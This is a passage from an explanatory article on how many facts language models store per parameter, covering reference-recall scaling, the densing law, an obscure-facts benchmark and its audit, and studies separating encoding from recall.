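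Smith and colleagues estimate that raising quality on that topic to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest model in the fitted range, which has 405 billion parameters. The largest model they tested, the mixture-of-experts DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rural topic.

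### How small models fail

The smallest models often produced text that looked like a reference but had inaccurate content. Llama 3.2 1B listed 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

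Larger models gradually got more details of references right. Llama 3.1 8B got 30 percent of references fully correct when checked, compared with 63 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version and 72 percent for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Models often named a real paper but gave the wrong year, authors or journal.

Larger models also recalled papers that were less well known. The real references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those from the 405-billion-parameter base model. Papers with more citations presumably appear more often in training text, so this difference is expected if larger models have a lower frequency cutoff. Smith and colleagues could not match about a tenth of these references in OpenAlex. The unmatched papers were probably obscure, so the true difference may be larger.

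### How far to trust the formula

The formula accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality across combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. Within single model families, size accounts for 74 to 94 percent of the variation, but each of those figures is based on only three to six models.

Much of the remaining variation depends on the model. The geometric mean across the 24 topics is about 38,000 papers, and for a topic of that size the formula predicts a quality of 0.15 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 across the topics and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. The two 405-billion-parameter models scored 0.64 and 0.70, close to the predicted 0.69. The formula therefore describes the general trend but is a poor way to predict how much a particular small model knows.

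The effect of topic frequency is harder to interpret than the effect of size. A topic with more papers may appear more often in training text, but it also gives the models more papers to choose from. The models picked which ten references to give, so on a broad topic they could pick famous ones, which a question about one particular paper would not allow. Smith and colleagues say that S mixes these two influences and that their study is observational. They did not train models with topic frequency set in advance, and model size varies along with training data across generations. The test also covers only one kind of fact, in English, and references may be unusually common in training text.

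One author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked its accuracy and excluded Smith's ratings. Human reviewers judged 288 references, and the service agreed with 94.4 percent of their ratings. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that it had failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one error. It never confirmed a reference that the reviewers considered fake. The authors also released the references from the open models so that others can check them, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying.

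### The signal-to-noise argument

Smith and colleagues chose the form of their equation by reasoning from superposition. A model recalls a fact only if its signal is stronger than the noise from overlapping directions, which they take to be proportional to 1/√N in a space of N dimensions. The argument then makes three assumptions:

- A fact that appears f times in training has a signal proportional to f^u.
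- The number of dimensions available for facts grows with model size as P^v.
- Frequency falls with popularity rank k as k^(−a).

The last fact a model can recall is the one whose signal just equals the noise. Its rank k\* satisfies

k\*^(−au) ∝ P^(−v/2), so k\* ∝ P^(v/(2au)).

Smith and colleagues measured the exponent a as about 1.23 across 65,026 research concepts in OpenAlex. If the signal is proportional to frequency and the number of dimensions is proportional to model size, then u and v are both 1 and k\* grows as P^0.41. A model with ten times the parameters would then recall only about 2.6 times as many facts.

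The last step, from the number of recalled facts to the S-shaped curve, is a convenient choice that does not follow from the theory. The curve has the right general shape because quality stays between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues could not measure u and v separately. They describe the theory as consistent with their data, but other explanations could produce a similar curve.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of size

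Accuracy on a test can rise with the logarithm of model size even if storage rises in direct proportion to size, provided that the questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of popularity rank. The theory's slow growth can therefore be consistent with the experiments on invented biographies and company records, where capacity rose in direct proportion to the number of parameters.

Rank M facts from most to least common, and suppose a model stores the most common ones until it is full. With P parameters, a capacity ratio of c and an average cost of b bits per fact, it stores the first K = cP/b facts and gets a question right only if the fact is among them. Now suppose a test has as many questions about ranks 1 to 10 as about ranks 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on up to M. The share of questions about the first K facts is log₁₀ K / log₁₀ M, so

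accuracy = (log₁₀ P + log₁₀(c/b)) / log₁₀ M.

Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount, 1/log₁₀ M. As an example, take 10 billion facts and a model that stores one fact for every 100 parameters:

| Parameters | Facts stored | Accuracy, questions even over log rank | Accuracy, every fact equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 60% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 70% | 0.1% |
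| 10 billion | 100 million | 80% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 90% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns describe the same models. If questions were drawn at random from all 10 billion facts, the smaller models would score close to zero, and each tenfold increase in size would multiply the score by ten.

Questions that reflect how often subjects come up are spread roughly evenly over log rank. Under Zipf's law, the facts ranked 10 to 100 receive about as many mentions in total as those ranked 1,000 to 10,000. If people ask about facts in proportion to how often texts mention them, each tenfold range of rank gets about the same number of questions. Test designers often depart from this pattern on purpose, for example by choosing questions that current models get wrong.

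If a test covers only part of the range, with questions spread evenly from rank k₁ to rank k₂, accuracy stays at zero until the model stores k₁ facts, then climbs by 1/log₁₀(k₂/k₁) for every tenfold increase in size and reaches 100 percent at k₂. A more gradual cutoff between stored and missing facts would give an S-shaped curve like the one Smith and colleagues fitted. Pythia's gain of 21 points per tenfold increase in size would correspond to questions spread over nearly five powers of ten in rank. This estimate is rough because real tests mix several kinds of fact, each with its own range.

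A straight line on a plot of accuracy against log size does not prove that storage is proportional to size. If the number of recalled facts grew as P^0.41, where P is the parameter count, as in the signal-to-noise argument, accuracy on the same questions would still rise in a straight line, but 0.41 times as steeply. The evidence for proportional storage comes from the experiments that counted stored facts, and benchmark scores cannot replace it.

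The logarithm also explains why Kandpal and colleagues estimated such enormous sizes for rare facts, because each further gain of the same number of points requires multiplying the size by the same factor again. Storing more facts per parameter would have the same effect as increasing the model's size by the same factor, because the formula multiplies P by c/b. In the example with 10 billion facts, doubling either one would add 3 points.

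## Whether newer models store more facts per parameter

Tests of open models show little or no rise since 2023 in the number of obscure facts stored per parameter, though they don't rule out slow progress. Small models improve quickly on general tests, where a new one often matches a much larger model from a year or two earlier. If facts per parameter were rising as fast, the link between size and knowledge would weaken with every release.

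### The densing law

To measure the improvement, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared models from different years with a common reference. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and used them to predict the score of a model of any size that had the same kind of training. A model's capability density is then

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need for the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it does about as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

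Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models that had received only pretraining. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and four tests of logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density among the available models grew exponentially:

ln ρ_max = 0.0073 t + B,

where t is the number of days since the release of Llama 1 in February 2023 and B is a constant. On this formula, density doubles every 95 days. The version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

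Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and cleaner training text. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They acknowledge that some developers include material resembling the benchmarks in pretraining, which inflates scores. The exact rate is also uncertain because the reference models all have fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of a larger model has to be extrapolated. Even so, small models have clearly become much better at these tests.

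### Why facts should behave differently

Li argues that this progress should not extend to facts. A better design or better examples may let a model learn a skill with fewer parameters, but a founding year takes about 9 bits to store in a 2026 model, as it did in a 2023 one.

The argument limits how far facts per parameter can rise, but some increase is still possible. Better training could free room for facts by storing skills and language more compactly. If facts take up half of a model's capacity and skills and language the other half, halving the room for skills and language would increase the room for facts by 50 percent. The most this could do is double the room for facts, if skills and language needed none at all. Models may also have unused capacity, since real ones probably store less than the 2 bits per parameter found in the biography experiments.

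Neither source of growth could sustain a doubling every 3.5 months for long. Over the 32 months that Li's data cover, that rate would multiply facts per parameter by nearly 600. If models stored 0.1 bits per parameter at the start, they would need to store more than 50 at the end, but most models use only 16 bits for each parameter. The densing law therefore cannot hold for arbitrary facts for more than a few years, but a slower rise is possible.

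### A benchmark of obscure facts

To measure factual knowledge separately from skill, Li assembled a benchmark called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common facts to very obscure ones. The questions cover, for example, the capital of Norway in tier 1, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810) in tier 5, and the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada) in tier 7.

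GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82 percent of those it proposed fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. He therefore took most of the difficult questions from databases. Wikidata supplied 557, and records of computer scientists supplied 345. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them.

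Six models of increasing size determine the tiers. The smallest is Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the fifth is Kimi K2.5, with one trillion parameters, and the last is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six models got wrong. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

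A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers. For 93 open models, Li fitted the line

score = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where N is the number of parameters in billions (total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, since these predict the score better than active ones). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

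### Scores over time

If newer models stored more facts per parameter, they would score higher than older models of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the formula:

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

For these models, doubling the size adds about 0.045 to the score. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should gain 0.045/3.5 = 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), or 1.6 points a year, which is about a tenth of the prediction and not distinguishable from zero.

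The test is much stronger evidence against fast growth than against slow growth. At the top of the interval, a new model would match one twice its size from about 13 months earlier, and at the central estimate, one from nearly three years earlier. Leaving out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters raises the estimate to 0.0020 a month, while allowing for whether a model reasons before answering lowers it to 0.0008. The test also measures the trend across all the models, so it could miss faster improvement in the best model at each date, which is what the densing law describes.

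Accuracy has changed little across three generations of Google's Gemma models. On tier 3, Gemma 2 27B answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, Gemma 3 27B 64 percent and Gemma 4 31B 68 percent. On tier 4, the figures were 32, 36 and 34 percent.

Li ran the same kind of test on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

| Test | Open models | Change per month at a fixed size |
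|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 points |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 points |

Most of the table fits the claim that skills compress and facts do not, but MMLU fits it less well. Xiao and colleagues use MMLU to test knowledge, yet models of a fixed size have kept improving on it. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions for cybersecurity certificates. Newer models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did about as well as much larger, older ones, which the paper attributes mainly to better-chosen training data.

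Exams mostly cover material that textbooks and websites repeat many times, and models can also answer multiple-choice questions by recognizing the right option or eliminating wrong ones. Newer models may therefore be better at storing common facts without being better at storing rare ones. The SimpleQA result supports this, but it comes from only ten models.

### The first version and its audit

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from spring 2026, subtracted a point for each wrong answer and estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found serious problems with that estimate.

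The paper's text stated that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. Small models tend to guess when they do not know an answer, so the penalty should have pushed their scores on the hard tiers well below zero. Raising them to zero flattened the line relating score to size, so the same difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. At the first version's slope of 0.147, each additional 4.4 points doubled the estimated size.

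The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about people or places that share a name with others. Correcting both problems lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters and their estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. The fit was also looser without the floor, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815.

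The time result held up in every check. The first test found a change of −0.0010 a month, against a prediction of +0.0117. The two researchers repeated it while allowing for differences between developers and between model families. They also ran it without the models that reason before answering, without the models that define the tiers, and with and without the floor. The change stayed between −0.004 and +0.004 a month. Even +0.004 is only about a third of the prediction, though it would still mean a doubling roughly every 11 months.

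The paper's author accepted the criticism. He replied that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. He listed twelve combinations of scoring and fitting choices, which put GPT-5.5 at between 1.9 trillion and 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

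In the revised version, a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a declined one, so no tier score can be negative. Li also removed 89 questions from the scoring, leaving 1,311. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The abstract still gives the first version's figures for the fit and the time test.

The new scoring makes models that often decline to answer look smaller than they are. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but without reasoning it scored 60 percent, which corresponds to about 180 billion parameters under the formula. On tier 6 it answered 16.5 percent of the questions correctly and 8 percent incorrectly, so it must have declined most of the rest. With reasoning, it scored 77 percent, which corresponds to about 2.2 trillion.

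Newer models could therefore know more without scoring higher if they decline to answer more often. This probably does not explain the flat trend, because the first version's penalty favored declining over guessing, and that version also found no rise.

### How much of the straight line is built in

The way Li assigned questions to tiers partly guarantees a straight line. Qwen 2.5 0.5B should answer everything in tier 1 and nothing above it, because any question it got right went into tier 1. Its score should therefore be 1/7. By the same rule, the next model should score 2/7, and so on up to 6/7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The actual scores are close to these values:

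| Model | Parameters | Score implied by the rule | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 86% | 86% |

The five open models are spaced fairly evenly in size on a logarithmic scale. A line through their implied scores rises by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 points that Li found for all 93 models. The line's straightness and slope therefore depend a good deal on Li's choice of models, and a different set could have produced a bent line.

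Li acknowledges the circularity and reports that the fit stays almost as good (R² 0.907) when he predicts each model from a line fitted to the others. This check does not remove the problem, because a model left out of the fit still helped decide which questions belong to which tier.

The rule does not explain why the other 88 models, from many different developers, fall close to the same line. If size had little to do with factual knowledge, they would be widely scattered. The rule also does not cause the flat trend over time. If newer models stored more facts per parameter, a new model would still answer more questions than an old one of the same size, whichever tiers the questions were in.

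### Estimating size from memorized texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models can continue 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. This provides an independent check because it uses neither factual questions nor a ladder of models. Nearly every large training set contains such texts, often many times over, so differences between models should mostly reflect how much they can store.

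Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asked for the next word, with 100 fragments for each text at each of six lengths. He also used four obscure recent works as a baseline, to help separate memorization from general skill at predicting text. A standard statistical method then condensed each model's 444 accuracy figures into a single number, z, that separates the models from one another as much as possible. The method had no information about the models' sizes when it chose z. For 19 dense open models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size in billions closely followed

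N ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62z),

with an R² of 0.95. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two.

Nikolić did not test for changes over time, but his results make rapid changes unlikely. His 19 models include Cohere's Command R from August 2024 and two Qwen3.5 models from 2026. If the capacity for memorized text had doubled every 3.5 months, the Qwen3.5 models would have looked about 30 times larger than 2024 models of the same size, which would have been an obvious error. However, continuing a famous text is easier than answering a question about a rare fact, so this evidence applies more to storage in general than to rare facts.

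The method is less informative about closed models, because many of them may be mixture-of-experts models, for which it gives only a minimum size. For the 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, the minimum was always correct but ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. The minimum for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion parameters, while Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion. Both could be right, so neither method can establish much about the size of a closed model.

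### What could still raise facts per parameter

The flat trend shows only what developers have achieved so far, so a parameter may be able to hold more. In the tests on scholarly papers, models of the same size differed a great deal in accuracy. Smith and colleagues nonetheless found that accuracy rose with size at about the same rate in each family, which suggests that better data or training has an effect like multiplying the parameter count of every model in a family by a constant.

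Developers could also change how often the training text states each fact. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73 percent of the names right but only 47 percent of the years. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence predicted, perhaps because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. They did worse than predicted on towns, since a town's founding year often appears only in the history section of one article. Text that states rarely mentioned facts more often, in varied wording, should help a model store them.

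The gains that Lin and colleagues got from rewritten Wikipedia material support this, as do the effects of extra exposures and source tags in the biography experiments. Longer training and rewriting take computing time, which developers may prefer to use for reasoning and programming, especially if their models can look up obscure facts with a search tool.

If a model now stores 0.5 bits of fact per parameter, raising that to 2 bits, the limit for its design, would increase its stored knowledge as much as quadrupling its parameter count. Storing more after that would require more parameters or a design that can hold more bits per parameter.

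## Whether a missing answer was never stored or cannot be retrieved

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. If this caused most wrong answers, a small model might store nearly as many facts as a large one but be worse at retrieving them, which would undermine the capacity explanation. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish a fact that was never stored from one that the model failed to retrieve, because both result in a wrong answer. Researchers therefore separate encoding (having a fact in the weights) from recall (producing it when asked).

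### Separate tests for encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and retrieval separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma 3 families. For example, one article says that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to Paterson's name and asked it to continue. In a second version, they added a question about the bassist after the same text. The passages average 116 words and do not contain the answer.

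To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different wordings, and the other two asked which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known only if it passed all four questions.

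The last two columns of the table follow from the published results.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Share of encoded facts known | Share of unknown facts not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 37% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 65% | 12% |
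| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 74% | 7% |

The smallest model fails mostly because it never stored the fact, while nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's failures are failures to recall facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the factual accuracy of the leading models, and that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily make those facts easier to recall.

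The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The share of encoded facts that a model can recall rises steadily with size, from 6 percent in the 1B Gemma model to 47 percent in the 27B model. Recall failures stay at 29 to 33 percent of all facts in the three larger models, even with reasoning, because larger models have encoded many more facts that they can fail to recall.

### How the design widens the gap

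One standard is stricter than the other. Suppose a model had a 70 percent chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 91 percent of the time, but all four questions only 24 percent of the time. The rules alone would create this 67-point gap. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller.

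GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 83 percent of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74 percent, and all four for 65 percent. For a reader who cares only whether the model can name the bassist, recall therefore fails on 17 percent of encoded facts, about half the reported 35 percent.

The passage also makes the encoding tests easier than the questions. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a reader could not guess from the passage alone, but a passage about a Glasgow band of the 1980s still rules out most bassists. If it reduces 500 equally likely answers to 20, the model needs only about 4.3 bits from its weights instead of 9. A model that has stored 5 bits about the fact could complete the passage but would usually get the question wrong without it.

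Some apparent recall failures may therefore be due to partial storage. This would explain why small models recall so few of the facts they have encoded, since a model short of capacity should store more of its facts incompletely. Calderon and colleagues did not measure stored bits, so this explanation is a conjecture. The finding that the leading models encode nearly all the facts does not depend on the study's standard for encoding, however, because it held even when the researchers required a model to get more than 99 percent of its answers right.

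### Reversed questions

Models often learn that A is B but cannot answer who or what B is, a pattern known as the reversal curse. A model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. For 40 to 50 percent of the unknown facts, the larger models failed only the reversed questions. The smaller models most often failed in both directions, as they would if the fact had never been stored.

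Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. When they gave the models four possible answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers infer that the models store the link in both directions.

That inference is open to doubt, because a model choosing between four bands can check whether each one goes with the Boardwalk, which requires only the link from band to club. Choosing among four options also takes just 2 bits of information. The result shows that the model has stored something about the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the club back to the band. If language models store the two directions separately, as the models of Lu and colleagues seem to have done with company records, some failures on reversed questions happen because the link was never stored.

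### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts, even ones that don't need to be worked out. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63 percent of its encoded facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 85 percent from the most visited fifth. Reasoning raised these figures by 20 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

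In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning improves recall, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. They then collected the facts the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Supplying the rest as a list, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the benefit.

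Related facts seem to make the right answer easier to reach, as the Wikipedia passage did in the encoding test. But when the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

A small model might gain less from reasoning because it has fewer related facts to draw on. The Gemma results fit this. Based on the published shares, reasoning recovered about 21 percent of the facts that the 27B model had encoded but did not directly know, and about 4 percent for the 1B model. However, Gemma 3 was not specifically trained to reason, and the researchers only prompted it to work step by step. The prompting made the larger Gemma models more likely to give at least one right answer in eight but less likely to be right consistently. The Gemma models' small gains could come from the lack of training, their size, or both.

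Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite trend, with less capable models gaining more from reasoning. However, they measured gains relative to each model's score without reasoning, so a model that starts low can double its score by gaining only a few points. Their weakest model was also fairly large, at 32 billion parameters (Qwen3 32B). Their result is therefore weak evidence about models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Further training might help these smaller models, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) can teach models to recall more of their stored facts through reasoning.

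### Giving the model the start of the answer

If a model has stored an answer but cannot retrieve it, a small hint should be enough for it to answer correctly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. They left out one-token answers, which the hint would have given away. The hint corrected 40 to 50 percent of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three least accurate, which all have 1 billion parameters or fewer.

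A hint to aid recall narrowed the gap between small and large models but did not close it. On the English part of a multilingual question set, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 19 to 51 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 52 to 73 percent, reducing the gap from 34 points to 22.

Even this result may overstate what the small model had stored, because a hint can help a model guess. Sok and colleagues note that someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. As a control, they also gave four models a wrong first token that was about as probable as the right one and began an answer of the same type. The models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They had evidently stored something about many of the answers, but the margin over chance is modest, so many correct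 answers could still have been guesses.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, measured the same thing without hints, using the probabilities that models gave to the first token of an answer. In 16 percent of the wrong answers from Llama 3.2 1B, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to a token that could begin the right answer. For Llama 3.1 70B the share was 47 percent, so errors in larger models more often come with some sign of the right answer.

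The headline figures, however, overstate how often the model was close to the correct answer. In about 80 percent of these cases, the model chose a suitable first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A probability of 0.2 for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to naming the economist. If we count only the cases in which the model chose a different first token, the share is much smaller but still rises, from 3.3 to 10.2 percent of wrong answers.

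### Restricting answers to a list

Some correct answers are marked wrong because of their wording. A model that answers "RATP Group" may get no credit if the answer key contains the company's full French name. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, removed this problem by limiting what a model can write, without changing its weights. For each question, a program collects every possible answer to that kind of question from a database, such as every owner listed there. It arranges the answers' official names in a tree of tokens, and at each step the model may choose only a token that continues one of the names.

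The researchers tested this on YAGO-QA, which has 19,137 questions. Since a question can have several right answers, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers the model gives. In another test, they replaced the list for each kind of question with a single list of 3.6 million names.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Any of 3.6 million names | Names that fit the kind of question |
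|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | Not tested | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9 | Not tested | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

With the list, the 3B model scores higher than the 8B model does without it. El Hamdani and colleagues take such results as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate what small models have stored. But the list helps the 8B model more, widening the gap between the two from 3.9 points to 8.7. On KAMEL, a harder set of questions, strict marking of the wording had hidden a large difference between the 8B and 70B models, which both score 8.7 without a list but 17.6 and 32.0 with one.

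The list also gives the model information. One question asks what the Washington Square Arch is made of, and the answer key requires "Tuckahoe marble". Without the list, the model answered "marble". With it, the model gave the exact name, but it is unclear whether it had stored the type of marble. The 70B model gained 13.7 points, of which only 3.5 came from the list of 3.6 million names. The rest came from using a shorter list that excludes names of the wrong kind, so most of that model's gain may come from having fewer candidates.

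### How recall failures fit the capacity account

By a rough calculation from the results of Calderon and colleagues, if every model could recall every fact it had encoded, Gemma 3 1B would know 14 percent of the facts, Gemma 3 27B 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent. The gap between the two Gemma models would grow from 36 points to 62. Poor recall lowers both models' scores, but it cannot explain why the 1B model does worse, which is mainly because most of the facts are not in its weights.

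For the largest models, recall is the main problem on facts of this kind. The facts come from Wikipedia, and the researchers picked ones that models were likely to have encoded. Even those on the least visited pages are well documented by the standards of the web as a whole. A score of 98 percent on such facts does not mean a model has stored 98 percent of the facts in its training text.

Results on Li's more obscure questions suggest that storage limits the largest models too. GPT-5 correctly answered 44 percent of the questions in tier 6, the second hardest. On tier 7, the best models answered only 22 to 28 percent correctly, partly through lucky guesses and a few questions that were too easy. Li also compared 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most on tiers 3 and 4 and did not help on tier 7. If the models had stored the answers to the hardest questions but failed to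 recall them, reasoning should have recovered some.

This evidence is indirect, because Li did not test encoding by giving the models source passages. Reasoning might also fail on a very obscure fact because the model knows nothing related to it. Models also differ in how obscure a fact must be before they fail to store it. Reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on tier 6 from 16.5 to 46.4 percent, so the model had probably stored many facts that it did not give without reasoning.

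### Guesses and refusals

Lucky guesses can earn a model points for facts it has not stored. Guessing adds little on open questions with many possible answers. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1 percent of questions about capitals. A model can guess any plausible year, but if 500 years were equally likely, only one guess in 500 would be right. Guessing matters much more on multiple-choice tests with four options, where one guess in four is right on average.

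Small models tend to guess when they don't know an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3 1.7B 784 questions. It answered 30 percent correctly and 51 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 19 percent. Every question it declined concerned events after its training text ended. It attempted all 296 questions about earlier facts, so refusals cannot have lowered its score on those. It still got about two thirds of the obscure ones wrong. When Kazei altered the model's internal state to suppress refusals, most of them became wrong answers, as expected for events the model could not have read about.

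Refusals can distort comparisons between models much more. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B each answered 5 percent of SimpleQA correctly, but Gemma declined 16 percent of the questions and Qwen 74 percent. Of the questions they attempted, Gemma got 6 percent right and Qwen 20 percent. Qwen might have scored below 20 percent on the whole test, because it may have attempted the questions it found easiest. But if it had stored the answers to any of the questions it declined, giving them would have raised its score, so in this pair the refusals probably hide some of the larger model's advantage.

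## Which parameters count: experts, precision, pruning and added memory

The limit of cP/b facts treats all parameters alike. But a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, models on phones often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, and some recent models include large tables that take almost no part in the computation. These cases test the capacity explanation better than comparing small and large models does, because they change how much a model can store while changing little else.

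### Experts that sit idle

The cleanest result comes from *Physics of Language Models*, which used invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward layer of GPT-2, which has 8d² parameters at width d, with 32 experts of 2d² each, and a router picked one expert for each token. With attention's 4d² parameters, each layer had 68d² parameters and used 6d² of them, or 8.8 percent, for each token. If only the active parameters held facts, capacity per total parameter would have fallen 11-fold. It fell 1.3-fold with 1,000 exposures per person and 1.5-fold with 100.

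The idle experts must hold most of the facts. A 1.3-fold drop from 2 bits leaves about 1.5 bits per parameter, counting all parameters. If only the active parameters stored those facts, each would have to hold about 17 bits, which is more than fits in the 16-bit numbers the models ran on.

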